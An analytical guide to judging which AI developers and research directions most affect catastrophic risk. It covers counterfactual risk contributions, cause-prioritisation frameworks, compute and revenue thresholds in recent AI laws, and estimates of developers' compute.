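# How to identify the AI developers and research directions whose progress most affects catastrophic risk

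## What it means for a developer or a research direction to have leverage over risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, either through misuse or because they escape human control. Estimates of this chance vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. A small number of companies train the most capable systems, so much of whatever risk exists depends on those companies and the research they draw on. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk has limited money, staff or authority, and has to judge where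 these would reduce it most.

People in different roles can reach different answers to that judgement without any of them being wrong. A grant-maker can fund research or advice but cannot compel a company to do anything. A regulator can, though usually only within its own territory. An evaluator with enough staff to test two new models a year does best to test those where the result could still change a decision. A researcher choosing a job has to consider how good she would be at it and what she would add beyond whoever would otherwise take it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, a gap that could easily outweigh the difference between two employers.

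### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical parameters, also called weights. Training means setting those parameters by running the model on huge amounts of data and adjusting them to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question.

Compute is the processing capacity that all this uses, which in practice means chips, data centres and electricity. Economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a developer's compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. The same chips can do any of these jobs, so a developer that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer left for research. Research compute is the part used for experiments, data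 generation and training. Compute is often counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip by its rated 8-bit operations per second. Better methods can substitute for chips, and a method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI": some writers define it by capability relative to the best existing models, some add a test of danger to public safety, some use training compute, and some call the term hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit define it by relative capability, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

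A fixed compute threshold is easier to check than a capability test, but it misses some models with frontier capability. The existing threshold rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys all attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute at inference. A capability test can catch such models, but the boundary it sets keeps moving.

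The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the benefits and dangers as inseparable, because the access that lets poorer countries build their own AI capacity also lets users remove the safeguards. Developers can't recall weights that others have copied, so pressure on a developer after release can do little to change the released model, though it can still change the next one.

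How soon others catch up matters too. Capability lag is the time a developer or group takes to match a capability the leader has reached.

### An invented example

Suppose developer A has a 50% chance of being the first to build a system with some dangerous capability, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Its risk contribution, the part of total catastrophic risk that comes from its systems, is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 percentage points.

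That number doesn't account for what would happen without A. If A vanished, a successor might take over its 50% chance of being first, but with a 12% chance of catastrophe. The risk on that path would then be 6 points, so total risk would rise by 1 point. A developer's counterfactual contribution is the risk with it minus the risk without it, once others have reacted to its absence. For A this is minus 1 point, so the world is slightly safer with A in it, even though 5 points of risk come from paths where A is first. Closing A would therefore raise total risk by 1 point, while keeping A and cutting its own chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% would lower total risk by 1 point, even though both measures target the same 5 points.

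Responsiveness is how far a given effort (money, regulation, staff, advice) would change what a developer or research field does. Leverage is how much that effort can change risk by acting on that developer or field. Both can differ from risk contribution. Suppose the example also includes a developer B, with a 20% chance of being first and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it is. A funder can spend $5 million on outside safety advice to either company. A listens to outsiders, and the advice has a 40% chance of lowering its chance of catastrophe, if it is first, from 10% to 8%. B mostly ignores them, and the advice has a 5% chance of lowering its corresponding figure from 15% to 10%.

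| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being first | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if first | 10% | 15% |
| Risk contribution | 5 points | 3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe with its successor | 12% | 10% |
| Counterfactual contribution | −1 point | +1 point |
| Expected cut in total risk from $5 million of advice | 0.4 points | 0.05 points |

The funder should choose A, where its leverage is eight times as great. A regulator that can only refuse a licence should refuse B, because refusing A makes things worse. An evaluator might also prefer B because of uncertainty that the table doesn't show. If experts agree that A's figure lies between 9% and 11%, while B's could as easily be 2% as 28%, the evaluator would learn far more from testing B's models. No single ordering of A and B is right for all three, and a published ranking of "the most dangerous developers" is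 of little use unless readers know which of these quantities it is based on.

### What happens without the developer

The successor's 12% is the weakest number in the example because it depends on the successor arriving when A would have. If A's disappearance delayed the dangerous capability, safety researchers would have longer to prepare for it. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the standard rate multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. A successor that arrived a year late would then carry a risk of about 4.5% instead of 12%, and losing A would reduce total risk by nearly 3 points instead of adding 1. The 4.5% is unreliable, because the 0.36 comes from a calibration that Gan calls illustrative and the calculation leaves out the extra months of exposure to existing systems. Still, whether a counterfactual contribution is positive or negative can depend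 on a delay that analysts can only estimate roughly.

Developers use the counterfactual argument too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. He may be right, but that would settle less than it seems to. Suppose there are five developers, each with the same 10% chance of catastrophe and each with an equally risky successor waiting. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each one's counterfactual contribution is zero, but the total risk is still 10 points. Counterfactual contributions need not add up to the total, so the fact that each is zero is no evidence that a rule binding all five would achieve nothing.

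The claim also assumes that rivals would behave the same way whatever the developer did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that one party's conduct affects how likely its adversary is to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A developer that enters the race is therefore partly responsible for the rival efforts it cites to justify racing.

Rivals' reactions also limit what one developer's restraint can achieve. Gan models three developers racing through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three developers follow a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance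 falls to 4.1%. If only one developer adopts the same restraint, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. If developers react this way, someone with influence over one developer's pace has less leverage than that developer's contribution to risk would suggest, while someone who can bind all of them has much more.

The same quantities apply to research. Suppose total risk across all the developers in the example is 11 points, and a new monitoring method would cut each developer's figure by a tenth. The method reduces risk by 1.1 points if nobody else would have found it in time. If there is an 80% chance that somebody else would have, its counterfactual contribution is a reduction of 0.22 points. A method that every developer adopts reduces the risk from all of them, which advice to one company cannot do. The same reasoning applies to research that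 raises capability, except that such research often increases risk. Its effect also depends heavily on how soon others would have published the result.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists have a related tool. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, credit Holden Karnofsky with first proposing that funders compare problems by importance (how much good would progress do?), tractability (how easy is progress?) and neglectedness (how little work is already under way?). In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, the three multiply together:

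$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The left-hand side is leverage per dollar, if "good done" means a reduction in catastrophic risk. On the right, the last two factors together give the progress that an extra dollar buys, which is responsiveness. For developer A, each point off its catastrophe figure takes half a point off total risk, because A has a 50% chance of being first. That half is the importance term. The $5 million programme takes an expected 0.8 points off A's figure, and 0.5 × 0.8 gives the 0.4 points in the table. (MacAskill and colleagues use the word "leverage" for something else, namely how much easier progress is at the current margin than on average over the whole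 problem.)

Importance depends on what counts as solving the problem. If the problem is "A is unsafe", a full solution brings A's figure to zero and removes its risk contribution of 5 points. If the problem is "A exists", a full solution adds a point of risk. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends the framework for comparing projects within one area as well as whole causes, but its longer guide warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "the team at A that decides on releases" will look like a better target than "A", so comparing A with B means little unless both are defined equally narrowly.

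Neglectedness is the hardest of the three to apply to developers. As MacAskill and colleagues note, it is a reason to favour a problem only where returns diminish. Suppose that outsiders already spend $50 million a year on safety at company A and $5 million at company B, that the two are equally receptive, and that progress grows with the logarithm of spending. Another $5 million then buys about seven times as much progress at B as at A. If returns are constant, it buys the same at either. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas but considers increasing returns more likely inside organisations, which include developers. For example, a company's only safety researcher may change nothing, while a team of ten could delay a launch. The guide also counts neglect as a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. If outside advisers avoid B because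 it never listens, their absence is not a reason to focus on B.

*Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) explains that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, now gives significantly more weight to importance when choosing causes than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability. It has found tractability hard to assess over the medium term, since a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Responsiveness is open to the same doubt, because a new law, a new chief executive or a public accident could make B responsive within months. A low score for responsiveness therefore deserves less confidence than a low estimate of B's chance of being first.

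### Key actors and their levers

Research on AI governance has approached the same question by studying the actors. The fullest account is Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), which defines key actors as those whose decisions will significantly shape the outcomes of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting the decisions of others. A lever is a tool that a key actor can use, such as a board's authority to pause research or a legislature's power to license. A pathway to influence is a way for someone else to get a key actor to use a lever well. Maas's pathways for developers include regulation, rules in the company's charter, pressure from employees and clear industry standards.

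These categories widen the search beyond developers to include chip makers, cloud providers, standards bodies and ministries as key actors, even if they never train a frontier model. A chip maker can have no risk contribution in the sense used above and still be worth a regulator's attention, because it affects every developer's compute.

Maas lists the actors without ranking them, and cautions that the importance of each differs hugely between worldviews. Maas also says that listing actors and levers does not settle which ones to approach or use. That choice requires a theory of change, an account of how a near-term action leads to a later result. The lists are also dated. The 2023 list of Chinese laboratories omits DeepSeek, whose open-weight models have since become a standard point of comparison. The taxonomy has aged better than the names, but it gives no quantities, and without them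 nobody can tell a funder to choose one option over another.

### The order of the work

Estimating those quantities takes several steps, in an order that follows from the example. The list of developers comes first, because a developer missing from it gets no estimate. Compute and budget figures then help estimate each developer's chance of being first. Measurements of who leads, and of how far others lag in capability, help predict who would replace a developer that disappeared and how soon. A developer's conduct affects its chance of causing a catastrophe and how it responds to outside effort. Capability research and safety research need a separate assessment, because a result from one laboratory can change the figures for all of them. An analyst can then combine these estimates into a ranking for a stated purpose, test how much the ranking depends on the least certain inputs, and decide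 in advance what new information should prompt a revision.

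## Drawing up the list of developers

Leaving out a developer that matters does more damage than including one that doesn't, since an unnecessary entry takes up a few hours of an analyst's time and is later removed. It therefore makes sense to start with a long list, and to know which developers each way of compiling it tends to miss. An analyst can choose developers based on what they say they want to build, the compute they use for training, the money they spend or earn, what their models can do, or expert recommendations.

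### What each criterion finds

An organisation's aims can be visible before it has built anything. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy proposal, ties its definition of frontier models to dangerous capabilities, but some of its authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. Stated aims can mislead, however. A two-person startup can announce that it is building AGI without having the means to do so, and a large company that has the means may talk only about better products.

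Training compute is harder to fake. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that regulators can define and verify it fairly easily. A high compute threshold also exempts small developers, since the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Caputo (2025) sees the same advantages as long as progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, but points to growing evidence that this period is ending. That would weaken any list based on training compute.

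Spending and revenue give different lists, because spending reflects what a developer is attempting and revenue what customers already buy. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) records revenue of $28 million for OpenAI in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. Its projected expenses on computing and data were about $416 million. Someone listing AI companies by revenue at the end of 2022 would have had little reason to include OpenAI.

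Capability is the criterion most closely related to risk, and a list based on it includes developers that get good results from little compute. But someone has to test the models first, and a developer may keep its best model private. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that if dangerous capabilities triggered legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A funder's private list creates no such incentive, so capability may be a better criterion for a funder than for a legislature.

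Experts can name organisations that publish no figures at all, though they are likeliest to think of the ones everybody knows.

In practice compilers mix these criteria. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has no formal selection criteria for the database that You and colleagues describe. It covers companies whose core business includes training their own models, and prioritizes those near the frontier in general-purpose capability and those with the most commercial significance. In September 2025 the database covered seven companies. The initial version left out firms that build products on other companies' models (such as Perplexity), cloud companies, chip makers and data vendors. Epoch AI also left out Alibaba, which it considers of high interest, because too little data was available. Absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't matter,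 especially if the company discloses little.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, made the most systematic attempt to list developers by their aims. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries.

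For both surveys, the researchers went through the field's journal and conference proceedings and earlier technical surveys, and ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. In 2020 they also used Crunchbase (a directory of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had made a visible update within three years, even if the update showed no technical progress. They classified each project by seven attributes: type of institution, whether it published its code, military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size.

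Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the list, but only 15 of these had started since the first survey. The first survey had missed the other 24, which were already active in 2017, and one more that had since become inactive. It had therefore found 45 of at least 70 projects, or 64%. GCRI's summary of the 2020 survey cites these misses as a reason to treat 72 as a lower bound too. Crunchbase led to 14 of the new projects and GitHub to 11, while readers' suggestions led to only one, which gives little support for relying on expert nomination.

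Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to survey individually, and they would have dominated the results. The choice was reasonable for a survey of aims, but every leading developer today relies on deep learning. The survey would have missed a laboratory that was making rapid progress with it but did not say it was trying to build AGI.

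The 2020 list is missing two of the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers these five, which are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The 2020 list included OpenAI and DeepMind under their own names, and Meta, then called Facebook, through CommAI, a project of its AI research group. It did not include Anthropic or xAI because they were founded in 2021 and 2023.

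So the survey found all five developers that existed in some form, which is a good result for a method based on stated aims. It also listed 69 other projects, and its measure of size would have been of limited help in choosing among the projects. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation efforts based in Lausanne that did not become frontier developers. No search in 2020 could have found the other two companies, which didn't exist yet.

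### Legal thresholds

Legislators need a criterion that a court can apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that puts whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute, under more scrutiny. The quantity has to be a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its systemic-risk category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the category. Three American states have since passed laws that combine a higher compute threshold with a test of the company's size.

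| Law | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Frontier models, and smaller models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models |
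| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Largely as in California and New York | Developers with revenue above $500 million |

(Distilling a model means using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.)

Which developers are covered depends on the details of each law. California's law covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so it can apply before a developer finishes its first model. New York's excludes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so it leaves out a cloud company that trains no models itself.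 In Illinois, the revenue test determines who must pay for a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the United States. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

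The drawback of New York's amendment is that it no longer counts companies that spend heavily on compute but earn little as large developers. The original act, as summarised on the legal news site JD Supra, identified large developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $400 million on training frontier models and sold nothing would be a large developer under the original act but not under the amended one, although it would still have the basic duties if one of its models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI would have been in much the same position in 2022, when its revenue was less than a tenth of the threshold.

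A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and rents for $2 an hour, then a run of 10²⁶ operations needs roughly 32,000 chips for three months and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ needs 3,200 chips for the same time and costs about $14 million. Many more organisations could afford those sums than the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count at the frontier. Not all of them will want to train such models, so the number that could afford to is only an upper limit on the number that will cross the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the American laws will increasingly rely on their revenue test to confine the heaviest duties to a few companies.

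### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage mainly on the developer itself. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a law could use spending on compute instead.

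They argue in part that model thresholds have already missed important systems. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that legislators failed to cover reasoning models because they designed their thresholds before such models existed.

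Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers use models to generate training data, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute for that counts. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, they would also have to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute that serves them might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states will answer these questions differently, and that developers will arrange their accounting of compute to stay just under the threshold.

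Their other argument is that some risks don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together as a system more dangerous than any of them alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug companies, whose pills stay the same after they leave the factory. Regulators oversee many banks as firms but approve drugs one by one.

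One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an evasion would be obvious. That seems right for the largest companies. They have less of an answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that a rule for big spenders would still be needed then, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for developers who spend less.

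This second gap matters more to an analyst than the first. A spending threshold covers the developers most likely to reach a new capability first but misses those that could reproduce it cheaply a year later. It would also have missed OpenAI in 2022, whose entire projected budget was about $545 million. It still has the problem of stated aims, because the sample wording counts research by its "express or foreseeable aim", and companies don't usually publish their research spending in that form. The three state laws combine the two approaches, applying a model test first and then a company test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

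### Company, laboratory, team or state

Whatever the criterion, the analyst has to decide what counts as one developer. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Google, and the compute figure depends on which of the two is listed. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, since it rents many to other companies and needs others for its own services. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, mostly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. The laboratory's compute is the better guide to its chance of being first, although a parent company can always give its laboratory more.

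The law tends to assess a developer together with its corporate group. California's revenue test includes affiliates, and the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer can therefore meet the revenue threshold because of the retailer's sales.

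GCRI listed projects instead. Its 2020 survey has separate entries for OpenCog and SingularityNET, though Ben Goertzel led both. Listing projects suits a researcher who wants to know what a particular group is building, but in a ranking it can lead to double counting and the bias towards narrow targets described in the first section. A team inside a company deserves its own entry only if it can decide something on its own, such as whether a model is ready for release.

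In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two AGI projects based wholly within a government, both Chinese, and no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They note that a serious military programme would probably be secret. A government may also fund or direct existing companies. Listing it separately would then count the same systems twice, so it is better to record its influence under those companies.

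A workable rule is to give one entry to each group that jointly decides what to train and when to release it, and to note the group's owners, suppliers and funders beside it. These notes matter for a company like SpaceX, which develops models through SpaceXAI and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. An entry covering only SpaceX's models would omit its influence over two rivals, but adding those rivals' risk to its own would count that risk twice.

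### Suppliers and governments

Some would list suppliers and investors instead of developers, because a large supplier or investor can affect several developers at once, including any that ignore outside advice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI has also put their share at about two-thirds. Capital can be just as concentrated. According to a press report in the database that You and colleagues describe, the Japanese investment group SoftBank provided 75% of a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025.

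Governments can go further and bind every developer in their territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving access to the newest chips only to developers who accept oversight. A developer who refused would then struggle to train a frontier model, even in secret. In a race like the one Gan models, power over every developer is far more valuable than influence over one.

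The case for suppliers is weaker than their market share suggests, because leverage depends on more than the ability to act. Cloud companies earn money from every chip they rent out, and Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. A developer turned away by one supplier can also look for another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is already in use for other purposes, but a well-funded developer could bid for it. Suppliers also have no direct say in how a developer tests its models or how much of its compute goes to safety.

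In the invented example from the first section, suppose that one cloud company serves both A and B, and that adding safety conditions to its contracts would cut each developer's chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Total risk would fall by 0.8 points, twice what the funder expects from spending $5 million on advice to A. The funder should approach the cloud company instead only if the same $5 million gives it better than a 50% chance of getting those conditions adopted. Those odds seem optimistic, since the company's customers could take their business elsewhere. Suppliers may therefore be a poor target for philanthropists but a good one for a regulator that can simply impose the conditions.

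Governments are also limited in what they can enforce. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the difficulty of verifying what AI developers do makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, on criteria the administration has not specified. If this is true, the officials who make those decisions belong near the top of any list of key actors, above several developers. Because the claim comes from an advocacy group, an analyst should seek confirmation from a developer before relying on it.

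An analyst still needs the list of developers, because judging how much risk a supplier or ministry could remove requires knowing which developers it affects and how much risk each one contributes. Suppliers and governments therefore belong on a second list, linked to the first.

### Checking for omissions

Chinese developers are the easiest to leave out by accident. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far because, it explains, the institute knows the American industry better. In principle, Epoch AI wants to include developers that have less compute but globally competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. A revenue criterion doesn't help, because China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. GCRI searched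 mainly in English, which may be one reason it found only five projects based in China.

Capability is a better criterion here, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can test the models. For example, Z.ai makes the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, but is absent from Epoch's list of compute users. An analyst can check who made the models near the top of the main capability rankings and add any developer missing from a list based on money or compute. Searching in Chinese should find some developers that the rankings miss.

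Well-funded start-ups without products have no revenue to report and no models to test, but their funding rounds are usually public. A developer needs several times the $140 million estimated above for a run of 10²⁶ operations, because it must also pay for staff and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than final training runs. Hiring is another clue. When several people who have trained frontier models leave together to start a company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, the company belongs on the list before it has released anything.

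Undisclosed projects are harder to list, but GCRI estimated how many it was missing. In 2020 it discovered six projects that had been active in 2017 but had no public website then, so no search that year could have found them. GCRI inferred that about six more might be hidden in the same way in 2020. This estimate covers only projects that eventually go public, which a state programme might never do.

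Compute estimates are of limited help in ruling out the largest secret projects. A developer using 32,000 chips would account for about 0.2% of the world's AI compute, far too little to show up as a gap in anyone's totals. Even a project as large as SpaceXAI, with about 600,000 H100e, would be less than half the size of the uncertainty about DeepMind's compute alone. Physical signs, such as a new data centre with no known tenant, are more likely to reveal a secret project. Undisclosed models inside known companies are less of a problem at this stage, because those companies are already on the list.

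It also helps to have two people compile lists separately and use the overlap to estimate how many developers both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked animals in a second. Suppose one list has 12 developers and the other has 10, with 8 in common. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two-thirds. If the second person also found two-thirds of all developers, there are about 15 in total, one more than the 14 on the combined list. This works only if the two people use different sources. GCRI's surveys can't be used this way because the second started from the first. Both people will also miss the same well-hidden projects, so the true number is probably higher.

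Whatever the searches find, the analyst should keep an entry for unidentified developers. In the invented example, A and B have a combined 70% chance of being first, which leaves 30% for everyone else. Dividing all of that 30% among named rivals would imply that the list is complete. The analyst should therefore reserve a few percentage points for unidentified developers, and more if the next search adds several serious ones.

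## Estimating each developer's compute and budget

A developer's compute is a first guide to its chance of reaching a dangerous capability before the others. Few developers publish how many chips they have, so analysts infer the number from financial accounts, electricity figures, buildings and chip sales. The errors in these estimates are often larger than the differences between developers.

### Which evidence to trust

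Audited accounts are the first source to use, because an outside firm has checked them and investors can sue a company that misleads them. They give exact dollar figures but often little detail about chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) draws partly on the prospectus that SpaceX filed in May 2026, before going public. SpaceX reports its AI laboratory and the social network X as one segment, and combines cloud rental with other infrastructure costs. Those combined costs rose by about $1.85 billion in 2025. Epoch AI could infer only that the laboratory was probably renting $1 billion to $2 billion of outside capacity a year, or 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each.

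Company announcements outside the accounts are unaudited, but they may give the figure an analyst wants. For example, OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. By its figures, capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts (GW), and roughly tripled again during 2025, to about 1.9 GW.

Observing data centres, for instance by satellite, can show when computing capacity came online if the company hasn't said. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of capacity for March 2026 but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch AI's satellite-based model indicated that Colossus 2, the newer of SpaceX's two main sites, had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Observers can use this method to estimate how much computing hardware a building holds, but not to tell whose work runs on it.

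Chip sales are more useful for estimating the industry's total compute than any single developer's. Nvidia and other suppliers record revenue on delivery, and Epoch AI assumes the chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters later. The cloud company CoreWeave had cut this delay from about three months to weeks by late 2025, but overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months early that year.

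Press reports of leaked documents range in reliability from nearly as good as accounts to little better than rumour. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial blog post by capefearadvisors, says that the writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public and that the Financial Times verified them. The accounts put revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That is near the $16.3 billion that separate reports gave for OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because OpenAI also rents from other companies and may pay Microsoft for things besides compute.

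Rivals' claims come last, because a rival has a motive to shade them and may be guessing.

This order is only a rule of thumb, because a less reliable figure can take fewer assumptions to convert into a number of chips. For that reason, Epoch AI bases its OpenAI estimate on the unaudited power figures and uses the spending figures as a check.

### OpenAI, from megawatts to chips

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW, or 1,900 megawatts (MW), is rounded to the nearest 100 MW, but the rounding matters less than what the figure covers. A data centre uses electricity for cooling and other overheads as well as for its computers, and OpenAI didn't say whether it had counted these overheads. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment, which is how the industry usually quotes power. If it covers the whole site, the computing equipment's power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7,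 and OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Definition of power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

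The last step depends on which chips the power was running. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia had recently been selling. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the capacity, so a megawatt of GB200s amounts to about 1,210 H100e. A fleet made up entirely of H100s would therefore come to 1.3 million H100e, and one made up entirely of GB200s to 2.4 million. The estimated mix, which includes some older A100 chips, averages about 892 H100e per megawatt:

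$$1{,}950 \text{ MW} \times 892 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.74 \text{ million H100e}$$

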